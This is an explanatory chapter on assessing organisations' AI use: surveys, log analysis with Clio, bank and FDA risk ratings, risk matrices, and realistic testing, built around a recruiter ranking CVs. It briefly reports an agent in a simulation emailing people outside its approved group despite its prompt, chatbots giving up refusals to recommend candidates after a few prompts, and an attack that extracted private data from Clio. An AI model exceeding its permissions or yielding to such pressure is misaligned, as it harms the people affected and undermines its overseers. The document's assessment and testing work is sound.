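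Workplace surveys are often much smaller. In *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, Pungitore and Mosier (2026) invited about 2,000 clinicians and medical students at one academic medical centre in Tucson, Arizona, to complete a survey about their use, for work, of AI tools that the institution neither supplied nor managed. Of the 44 who completed it, 43 had used such tools in the previous six months. More than 60% of respondents used AI to write emails or letters, and some used it for help with diagnosis.

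The survey doesn't show that nearly all clinicians do this, even in Tucson, because only about 2.2% of those invited responded, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. No one verified the answers, and the survey did not explain how to tell an institutional tool from any other, though the researchers repeated the count without the one AI tool the institution supplied. Even without a reliable percentage, a few credible reports of diagnostic use are reason enough for an assessor at the hospital to find out which tools people consult, and for which patients.

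### Interviews and observation

Interviews take longer than surveys, but they can uncover uses that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. An assessor might ask a recruiter to describe how she filled her last vacancy, from the first draft of the advert to the job offer, and note each point where she opened an AI tool. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues about AI-written scoring rubrics, which would probably not have come up in a survey about ranking.

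The assessor can also sit with the recruiter while she draws up a shortlist and learn things that seem too ordinary to mention, such as how far down the list she reads. But interviews and observation cover only a few people on a few days, and most people work more carefully when someone is watching. They also have reason to keep quiet about a use that breaks the rules. If the employer disciplines the first recruiter who admits to ranking applicants, others probably won't admit to it.

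### Analysing conversation logs

Logs of what people typed and how the system replied are the most direct record of the tasks they gave it. A popular chatbot produces far too many conversations for anyone to read, though, and many contain private information. Anthropic, the company that develops the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to find patterns in such logs without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

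1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out private details. For the recruiter's conversation, the answer might be "rank job applications against an advert".
2. **Cluster.** Clio turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest group centre and recalculating the centres.
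3. **Aggregate.** Clio discards every group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Another model then checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains some.

In its last step, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a broad heading such as writing assistance and work down to narrower tasks. The method's main advantage over a questionnaire, which covers only the uses its author has thought of, is that the analyst doesn't have to know in advance what to look for.

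To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the extracted answers and none of the final summaries. The checker is itself a model, but it was right on 98% of a set of difficult examples. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, extracted private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of Clio, so layered safeguards like these can still fail.

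Protecting privacy limits how much detail an analyst can see. Clio treats information as private if it could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees, so an analyst should never see a group that describes what one small employer's recruiters do. A higher minimum group size protects people better but hides more of the rare uses, which can be the most harmful. When Anthropic investigates abuse, however, it drops the minimum size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

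An employer that analysed its own logs would have to make the same choice on a much smaller scale. A team of eight recruiters may be too small to keep anyone anonymous. The employer could report the tasks without saying who asked for them, but people might well guess.

The questions the model is asked also affect the results. In 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside research groups use it for their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading groups, and that the error is hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. According to the report's appendix (2026), a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial, so Anthropic recommends letting it answer that there is nothing notable. An employer that asked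 which hiring decision each conversation supported could easily make the same mistake, because the model might name a hiring decision even when the user only wanted a paragraph polished.

### What usage studies have found

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues from OpenAI and academia drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. After software removed personal details, models sorted the messages into categories that the researchers had fixed in advance. Fixed categories make it easier to compare months, but they can hide new uses. For example, the "Writing" category includes summarising and critiquing text that the user supplies, so a recruiter's request to critique an applicant's CV could be counted with a request to polish an advert.

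By June 2025, about 27% of messages were related to paid work, down from 47% a year earlier. The number of work messages had more than tripled, but personal use had grown faster. Writing made up 40% of the work messages, and about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to change existing text. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. An earlier estimate had ranked therapy and companionship first among uses, but its author compiled it by hand from online posts and articles, and people who write about their chatbots online are not a random sample of users.

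Newer reports from Anthropic describe what people get from a conversation. In its June report on Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) found that 93% of conversations produced an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%) or a document or report (15%). The type of output was often not enough to determine its purpose. For example, 42% of translations were for work and 44% were personal. Use also seems to be spreading across more tasks. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's website in the three months to February 2026.

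A Stanford University team, one of the outside research groups, studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic reports that the team found people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, in more than half of them. The team had expected a lower share because earlier research suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. However, the figure depends on Claude's reading of each conversation, and Anthropic warns in its guidance for the researchers that Claude's descriptions can overstate safety problems.

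These studies have a large gap for anyone assessing a workplace, because the ChatGPT study excluded the Business, Enterprise and Education plans and the Stanford study covered no Team or Enterprise accounts. The work messages in the ChatGPT study, an estimated 716 million a day in June 2025, all came from consumer plans. Some of the senders must have been employees using accounts their employers had never approved, but others were self-employed or had permission, and the study's data can't be used to tell them apart.

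Anthropic also says that chat logs no longer fully capture how people use AI, because agents now do much of the work in long sessions. When people wrote a blog post or article with Claude in a chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, its agent for programmers, the median session for the same kind of output had a single human prompt. An assessor can learn little about a session like that from the prompt alone, and needs the record of what the agent did.

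### Who can see what

A provider can see prompts and replies where its contracts and privacy rules allow, but it seldom sees the decision that follows. For example, a provider could learn from an assistant's logs that someone had ranked three hundred applicants, but not whether that person went on to read the CV ranked 140th or whom the employer hired. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the basic limitations of Clio, which analyses conversations but not what people do afterwards.

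If the provider built the assistant on another company's model, that company may know even less about how the assistant is used. It may see requests from the assistant without knowing which employer sent them or why. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that model developers learn how people use their models only if a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from its customers, and passes the information on.

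The employer, by contrast, knows which vacancy the ranking was for and who drew up the shortlist, and it can find out a year later how the new employee is doing. But it usually doesn't know what data the model was trained on, why the assistant ranked one applicant above another, or whether the provider has changed the model since the last vacancy. Participants in the workshops said they had little idea what outside suppliers' applications did with their data, or whether they could trust those applications.

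The provider and the employer could pool what they know, but Rao and colleagues describe legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to disclose how they use its product. An employer can avoid some of these obstacles by asking, in the contract, for reports on its own accounts and for notice of new features and model changes, and it is in a better position to ask before it signs.

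Such a contract doesn't cover personal accounts. One workshop participant described the difficulty of not knowing who was using which systems, including on personal devices. If a recruiter ranks applicants with her own chatbot account at home, neither the employer nor the assistant's provider has a record of it. The chatbot's provider may hold the conversation, but it doesn't see whom she invites to interview. The employer sees only the shortlist, and would probably have to ask her to learn how she made it.

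## Rating the risk of a use

Once the employer knows that its recruiters rank applicants with the writing assistant, it has to decide how much scrutiny that use needs. It can't examine every use of every tool equally closely, so a risk rating, usually a label such as low, medium or high, helps it reserve its strictest tests and controls for the uses that could do most harm. Large US banks have rated their statistical models under official guidance since 2011, and much of their method suits other organisations.

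### Materiality in bank guidance

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied heavily on models that underestimated how many investments could fail together. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, gives this as the reason for SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk issued in April 2011 by two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). On 17 April 2026, these two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

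The regulators assess a model's overall risk by considering its inherent risk in light of its materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, for example from its complexity, assumptions and data quality. Exposure is how much the model's output counts in the bank's business decisions, which a bank can sometimes measure by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank relies on the model for, and a model that helps it meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. A crude formula may be acceptable for a handful of small loans but not for most of a bank's mortgages.

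If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. The employer could have treated the assistant this way when approving it for adverts, noting that any use on applicants would need a new rating.

The regulators also warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if someone misapplies it. When a bank extends a model to a new use, they advise it to consider further analysis of that use and its limitations, and to review the existing controls. Even a brief review would have shown the employer that its main control on adverts, reading the whole text, has no equivalent for rankings.

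SR 26-2 is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it would not cover the writing assistant even if the employer were a large bank. Each bank has to decide for itself how to govern such tools.

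*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still deal with the risks of these tools. The American Banker article is more critical of the regulators. It accepts that the old framework did not fit large language models, but argues that removing it without a replacement is dangerous. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

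An employer that borrows this method should broaden the definition of risk to include harm to applicants. The regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Under that definition, an employer would count the cost of hiring the wrong person but might leave out the harm to a good applicant it rejected, because her loss never appears in its accounts.

### Influence and consequence

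The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes a method that puts more emphasis on the decision the AI informs. Its draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first states the question it wants to answer, then the model's role in answering it and any other evidence it will use. It then separately rates model influence, which is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. Model risk is the combination of the two.

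The FDA gives two invented examples. In the first, a drug under development can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in the clinic for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A wrong decision could leave someone at home with a life-threatening reaction, so the consequence is also high. The risk is therefore high.

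In the second example, a manufacturer uses cameras and an AI model to check that vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. This independent check makes the model's influence low and brings the risk down to medium.

The employer's system ranks applicants to help a recruiter decide which ones to consider. The ranking is the only evidence she uses for applicants below the point where she stops reading, so its influence on those decisions is high. Losing the chance of a job is less serious than a fatal reaction, but an employer could hardly call it minor.

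Sampling, as with the vials, would partly remedy this, though it protects applicants as a group much better than it protects any one of them. The recruiter could also read thirty CVs drawn at random from the lower part of each list to see whether the assistant often misplaces good candidates. If it did, she would have to read the rest of the pile, much as a manufacturer would hold back a batch whose sample failed. If the sample looked fine, the woman in 140th place would still depend entirely on the ranking unless her CV was among the thirty.

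In a footnote, the FDA advises companies to consider the severity and probability of harm, and mentions that some methods also count how easily someone could detect the harm. Ease of detection greatly affects the ranking.

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft, which it marks as not for implementation. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that high-level turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. An employer can still use the idea in the meantime.

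### Risk matrices

A simpler and very common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other. The Australian government's *Threshold assessment*, a form for agencies that plan to use AI, has five levels of each. Likelihood runs from rare to almost certain and consequence from insignificant to severe, and each of the 25 combinations has a rating of low, medium or high. For example, an unlikely event with minor consequences is low risk, and a possible event with major consequences is high risk.

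Officials use the grid to answer nine questions, such as whether the AI might discriminate unfairly or influence decisions that affect people, and give a short reason for each rating. If every risk is low, a contact officer can recommend skipping the full assessment, but an executive sponsor must agree. A single medium rating makes a full assessment compulsory, unless the agency changes the use or its controls until every risk is low.

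On the question about discrimination, the employer might rate harm from the adverts as unlikely and minor, which gives a low risk. It might rate discrimination by the ranking as possible and its consequences as major, which gives a high risk. This takes an hour or two and needs no data, but the assessment covers only the use written on the form. The earlier *Risk assessment for use of AI*, which has the same matrix, also ties the rating to the intended scope, and it tells agencies to consult relevant stakeholders about likelihood and consequence. In recruitment these would surely include applicants, who know better than the employer how losing a chance at a job affects them.

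### Permissions, reversibility and approval

An agent can act before anyone reads its output, so its rating also has to cover what it can do. The OCC (2026) addressed this in a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework suggests that banks rate a use by its potential consequences, how much agency they give the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

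*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further risk factors, including whether anyone can reverse a decision and how broad the agent's permissions are. The firm says the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

Consider again an agent working in the employer's recruitment mailbox. If it can only read messages and list missing references, a mistake does little harm until someone acts on the list. If it can send reminders, an unnecessary one may annoy someone, but an apology will usually fix that. If it can reject applicants, a mistake may be impossible to reverse, because the applicant may have taken another job by the time anyone notices.

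The employer should base the rating on what the agent's permissions allow, not just on its instructions. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent sometimes emailed people outside the approved group even when its prompt stated the conditions. An instruction such as "never reject anyone" should therefore lower the risk rating less than a setting that prevents the agent from sending email.

Human oversight can mean approving each action before it happens, or watching the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Watching may be enough for an agent that sorts messages into folders, but it is nearly useless for one that sends rejections to job applicants, because they arrive within seconds. Approval is better, but someone who approves three hundred rejections in an afternoon probably isn't reading them. Morrison Foerster also lists the volume of work among the factors that should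 determine how closely people are involved. It may take less work to let the agent draft the rejections and have a recruiter who has looked at the applications send them.

### A worked rating for drafting and ranking

A rough calculation helps to show why the two uses of the writing assistant deserve different ratings. All the figures are illustrative.

Expected uncaught errors = cases × error rate × share not caught

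Suppose the employer drafts 200 adverts a month. The assistant makes a significant mistake, such as a wrong salary, in 4% of them, and the recruiter and hiring manager miss one mistake in ten:

200 × 4% × 10% = 0.8 uncaught errors a month

Suppose that the recruiters also rank applicants for some of the posts, and that 1,000 of these applicants each month are qualified. An error here means that the assistant places a qualified person, whom the recruiter would otherwise have considered, below the point where she stops reading. The assistant does this to 4% of them, and nobody catches it because nobody reads their CVs:

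1,000 × 4% × 100% = 40 uncaught errors a month

Ranking produces fifty times as many uncaught errors as drafting, before the employer considers how serious they are. The assistant is equally accurate in both uses, but ranking involves five times as many cases, and its errors are ten times as likely to go uncaught for lack of a check. A better check would therefore do more for applicants than halving the number of CVs.

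Not all of the forty errors are additional harm, because a tired recruiter who reads three hundred CVs herself will also overlook good people. The employer should compare her errors with the assistant's before deciding whether to ban the ranking. The total also doesn't show who the forty people are. If the assistant tends to mark down people with career gaps, many of the forty could be parents who took time off to raise children.

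The comparison also depends on the unit, because the calculation counts adverts for drafting and people for ranking, and one bad advert can affect many people. If each uncaught error were an unnecessary requirement that stopped fifty suitable people from applying, 0.8 errors a month would also affect forty people. An invented requirement might well go unnoticed while it deters applicants, because people who don't apply seldom complain. A wrong salary is unlikely to deter as many, since applicants can ask about it. The employer should therefore rate adverts whose requirements the assistant chooses separately from those where it only improves the wording.

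### When error rates differ

Assuming equal error rates made the sums easy, but the rates almost certainly differ, because drafting and ranking require different abilities. Without a test, the employer doesn't know which task the assistant does better, but it can repeat the sums with other invented rates to see how much the difference matters.

If the assistant made mistakes four times as often in ranking as in drafting, it would misplace 16% of qualified applicants, or 160 a month. If it made them a quarter as often, it would misplace 1%, or 10 a month, which is still more than twelve times the figure for drafting.

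The two uses would have equal numbers of uncaught errors only if the ranking's error rate fell to 0.08%, fewer than one qualified applicant in a thousand. An employer can see that this is unlikely without knowing the true rate. It can therefore give the ranking a high risk rating now, and stop it or limit it to a trial until a test with real recruiters and realistic CVs replaces the 4% figure with a better estimate.

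### Weaknesses of ratings

Very different risks can get the same label. In the Australian matrix, an almost certain event with insignificant consequences and a rare event with severe ones are both medium risks, as are nine other combinations. In the recruitment example, one use has 0.8 uncaught errors a month and the other has 40, but the employer would probably rate an error over a year as almost certain in both, so the likelihood ratings wouldn't show the fifty-fold difference.

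The imprecise labels in a risk matrix do little harm when the matrix is used only to decide which uses need a full assessment, since any medium rating is enough to trigger one. They cause more trouble when managers rank projects by label or add labels up, because two medium risks have no meaningful sum. An employer can avoid much of the problem by writing the estimated number of errors and the worst plausible harm next to each label.

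The share of errors that people catch is probably the easiest figure to get wrong. Ratings in the *Threshold assessment* are meant to take account of planned controls, so a control lowers the rating before anyone knows whether it works. The employer could write that a recruiter reviews every ranking and catches nine errors in ten, which would reduce its forty uncaught errors to four. If she caught only one in ten, 36 would remain. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed biased recommendations when choosing between candidates, so a catch rate of one in ten is at least as believable as nine in ten.

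An employer should therefore give a reviewer credit only for errors she has caught in a test, and otherwise assume that she catches none. This will sometimes be unfair to a careful reviewer, but it is better to run an unnecessary test than to harm applicants by rating a reviewer too high.

Errors from small uses can also add up. If 25 teams each have a use that leaves two uncaught errors a month, they produce 50 in total, more than the ranking does, although each team might reasonably rate its own use as low risk. Uses may also depend on one another. If a recruiter has the assistant write a job description, then a scoring rubric from the description, then a ranking from the rubric, a mistake in the description can carry over into the rubric and the ranking. The Federal Reserve guidance advises banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, and to look for shared data, assumptions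 and methods that could make several models fail at once. The employer's teams all share the assistant's underlying model, so one bad update from the provider could affect every team.

The OCC, by contrast, says its framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk, and wants examiners to consider how AI affects existing categories of risk, such as credit and compliance. This makes some sense, because a total that combined badly worded emails with lost jobs would mean very little. A reasonable compromise is to add up the risks of uses that affect the same people in similar ways, and to keep a separate list of all uses that rely on the same model.

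People who propose a use often have reason to rate its risk low. A recruiter with two days to shortlist several hundred applications won't welcome a full assessment, and her manager may not either. But they also know the most about how the ranking works, so the employer can't leave them out of the assessment. The bank guidance addresses this problem with "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. At the employer, this might be someone outside recruitment who can stop the ranking from being used.

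A second signature is a weaker safeguard if the person signing wants the project to succeed. The American Banker article points out that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had a risk committee too. Reviewers should ask for the evidence behind each figure, especially the share of errors caught. A small employer may have nobody who is both expert and independent, but it can still ask an outsider to check a few of its low ratings every year, since nobody else is likely to look at those again.

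### When to rate a use again

A rating can become outdated as soon as the use changes. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. An employer should decide in advance what counts as one. For the writing assistant and the mailbox agent, any of these events would be a good reason for a new rating:

- Staff give the system a new task or a new kind of data.
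- Another team starts using it, or its output begins to affect a different group of people.
- People rely on it more, as when recruiters who used to read the top thirty CVs now read only ten.
- The number of cases passes a limit that the employer set with the original rating.
- The provider changes the model or adds a feature.
- An agent gains a new permission, or someone removes an approval step.
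- A test, complaint or incident contradicts one of the figures behind the rating.
- The rating reaches an expiry date, which catches changes too gradual for anyone to report.

A recruiter who is asked to report "material changes" may read a little less of each list every month and never think that she has changed anything. Rather than rely on such reports alone, the employer can write down the assumptions behind a rating in a form that someone can check. The low rating for adverts assumed that nobody would paste a CV into the assistant. If the employer had recorded that assumption and checked the logs for CVs, it could have reopened the rating when the first CV appeared.

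## Testing a system in the setting where it will work

The employer's high rating for ranking applicants is based on two invented figures: the assistant misplaces 4% of qualified people, and recruiters catch none of those mistakes. A test can replace both with measurements. It has to include the recruiters as well as the assistant, because the share of mistakes recruiters catch depends on how they read the list.

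### From a worry to a measurement

People usually describe risks too loosely to measure. A manager may worry that recruiters "trust the tool too much" without knowing what too much trust would look like. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a way to turn such a worry into a test. The framework, from the proceedings of a 2026 conference, has six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses. The paper's example is a classroom chatbot.

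In the contextualize stage, evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the local community what they expect of the chatbot and what concerns them. One concern is over-reliance, meaning that teachers and students may leave decisions to the chatbot that they ought to make themselves. The evaluators define over-reliance as a construct, something they can't observe directly but can measure through its signs. In the identify stage, they decide what would count as a sign, such as teachers reviewing their material less, and choose methods that could detect it.

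The represent stage is the trial itself. Teachers who vary in school, seniority and experience with AI learn about the chatbot's known failures and how to report harm, then use it. Schwartz and colleagues suggest recruiting people who don't use AI as well, since it can still affect them. In the compare stage, the evaluators examine how often a teacher checks AI-written quizzes against the required learning outcomes. They combine this with chatbot transcripts, students' quiz results and records of what the teacher did next.

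Teachers and other stakeholders then discuss the results with the evaluators in the learn stage, and the extend stage continues the measurement after launch.

A teacher who skims every quiz will look careful if the evaluators only count reviews. The evaluators could also plant wrong answers in some quizzes and count how many she corrects. Similarly, the employer could move some strong candidates to the bottom of a practice ranking and count how many the recruiters find. If they found two of twenty, the employer's first estimate would be that recruiters catch 10% of such errors.

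Schwartz and colleagues describe the scoring rubrics under the compare stage, which comes after the trial. An employer would do better to write them before the trial, because people who have seen the results may choose a measure that makes the tool look good, even without meaning to.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification*, whose three authors also worked on CIRCLE, covers CIRCLE's contextualize stage in more detail. In its example, an imagined railway company buys a tool to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs as rail operations controllers. The tool includes a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about candidates. The evaluators write a "context brief" describing how the tool could affect hiring. Recruiters short of time may default to choosing the top-ranked applicants, the chatbot's summary may shape their view of a candidate, and the ranking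 may not account for the skills a controller needs when trains are disrupted.

The brief also lists what the company doesn't know, including how often recruiters override the ranking, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether recruiters read the summary or the application first. Evaluators can't answer these questions from the model's outputs, so they have to observe recruiters at work. They can use cheaper tests for questions about the model alone, such as whether it gives the same CV the same score twice.

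Both works are proposals with illustrative cases, and neither shows that organisations using these methods make better decisions. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams may be unable to carry it out alone. The method also relies on policies, process maps and incident logs, which are often incomplete. A small employer could still use the main idea by asking a few recruiters and applicants what worries them, then agreeing on one observable sign of each worry.

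### Cases sampled from real use

The simplest realistic test uses a random sample of cases from actual work. The employer could take 200 CVs from past vacancies and ask two experienced recruiters to mark the qualified applicants without seeing the assistant's ranking. It could then count how many of those applicants the assistant had ranked too low. This would take a few days, and most of the cost would be the recruiters' time.

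*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to comment on clinicians' notes during a visit. The quality team at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, reviewed 100 random cases in which clinicians had used the first version of the tool, and scored its advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one because the notes contained too little information.

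The team found no harmful advice, but 99 cases are too few to rule out a fairly common problem. If something never happens in *n* independent cases, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about

3 ÷ n

For Penda's audit, that is about 3%. In the worked rating, the ranking produced as few uncaught errors as the adverts only if its error rate fell to 0.08%. To show a rate that low, the employer would need the ranking to handle about 3,750 qualified applicants without an error.

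Penda kept the notes from before and after each piece of advice, so the team could also see what clinicians did with it. Clinicians often ignored correct and useful advice, which an audit of the outputs alone would have missed.

### Testing the product people actually use

A realistic question can still give a misleading result if the tester puts it to a different version of the system from the one people use. This problem affected a large test of voting information before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test from the firm Dewey Digital and describes it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven AI services. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers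 about 63 close races.

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten. The questions came from real searches, but people may word their questions differently for a chatbot or add where they live.

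NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable.

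Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the instructions and tools around a model are part of the system that people use. But Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, and the nonprofit's comparison, if sound, rebuts much of the objection. An outsider would need the paired answers from both routes to settle the dispute. The test still applies to products that other companies build on the developer interface, though each product adds its own instructions.

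NPR also ran its own test. Five chatbots at first refused to recommend candidates in New York races, but after two or three further prompts, four of them listed candidates for some of the invented voters. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. A test like NPR's can show that a refusal is easy to get around, but an assessor needs usage data to estimate how many people would get around it.

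Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts instead of the API. In five states, 160 users installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions. The extension asked each question twice with personalisation on, so that ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations, and twice with it off. The repeats matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting is unchanged. Two AI judges then rated the political slant of each answer on a seven-point scale.

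Personalised answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but a tester using a blank account or an API would have missed it. The study didn't measure errors about voting rules, so it can't settle the dispute over Claude. An employer can apply this lesson by testing the assistant through ordinary staff accounts, with recruiters' actual settings and saved history.

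### Replaying past requests

In a replay test, an assessor feeds stored requests from real use to a new version of a system and compares its outputs with the old version's. OpenAI calls its form of this test production evaluations. The company removes identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and checks that reply for misbehaviour.

If the writing assistant's provider announces a new model, the employer could run the CVs from twenty closed vacancies through the old and new models and see which applicants enter or leave the top ten. These real CVs would include the odd layouts, spelling mistakes and career gaps that invented test sets tend to omit. The employer can then repeat the test with little extra work at each update.

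A replay can fairly test only the next reply in a conversation. A recruiter's later messages responded to the old model's answers, and she might have asked something else if the answers had been different. Agents are harder to replay, because someone has to simulate how the mailbox or database an agent works with would respond.

The employer also knows how well the people it hired have done in the job, but not how those it rejected would have done. If the new model favours a rejected applicant, someone has to read her CV to judge whether that is an improvement. The employer should also check that it may lawfully reuse old applications for testing, since people sent them in to get a job.

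### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. The recruiters would shortlist applicants as usual while someone outside the team ran the assistant's ranking and kept it from them. Once the shortlist was final, an independent reviewer would read the CVs on which the recruiters and the assistant disagreed. This tests the assistant on current vacancies and applicants without letting an untested tool affect anyone's chances.

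*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, lists silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts among the controlled steps that often come just before a product's release. A silent trial can test a system's speed, among other things, on live work without putting anyone at risk. The main drawbacks are the time and reviewers it requires, because the organisation does the work twice and may have to wait months for enough cases.

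A silent trial can provide a comparison for people who see the output, but it can't show how people will react to it. Penda's second version of AI Consult checked notes in the background and issued a green, yellow or red response. A red alert signalled a serious problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before going on. The tool ran silently for clinicians without access, so that Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

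Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who didn't. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so it was more likely that clinicians weren't acting on them. It then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, and the share fell substantially. Without the group that didn't see the alerts, Penda might have credited the tool with resolving problems that clinicians would have resolved anyway.

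### Field tests with users

In a field test, real or representative users work with the system under realistic conditions. These tests are necessary because a system and its user can do worse together than the system does alone.

The current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, deciding what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers compared people using one of three language models with a control group. Those with a model chose the right care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions, although the models performed strongly on their own. Users and models gave each other incomplete information, and users had trouble making use of the models' suggestions.

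These were imagined illnesses, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully. But expertise doesn't guarantee a better result. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than those with conventional resources, though the model again did well alone. So an employer can't assume that an experienced recruiter using an accurate ranking will produce a good shortlist.

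The pilot of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's ARIA programme included tests of models alone, red teaming (in which people try to make a system fail) and field testing. The field testers used AI applications for set tasks, such as planning meals. Set tasks make results easier to compare, but a tester who isn't planning a real meal has little reason to check the answer.

The employer could make its own field test more demanding by giving recruiters three hundred realistic CVs, including some strong ones that the assistant had ranked low, and the usual two days to draw up a shortlist. Only half the recruiters would see the ranking. An observer could record how far down the list each recruiter read. The test would occupy several recruiters for two days and take much longer to prepare, but it would measure the whole process before any applicant was at risk.

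Watching people do their ordinary work can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. When Penda's staff observed clinicians at every clinic, they found that AI Consult was often too slow to be useful, because many clinics were sending requests at once. Engineers reduced the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicine, so even a fast warning came too late. Penda had to change both the software and the way those clinicians worked.

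### Live pilots

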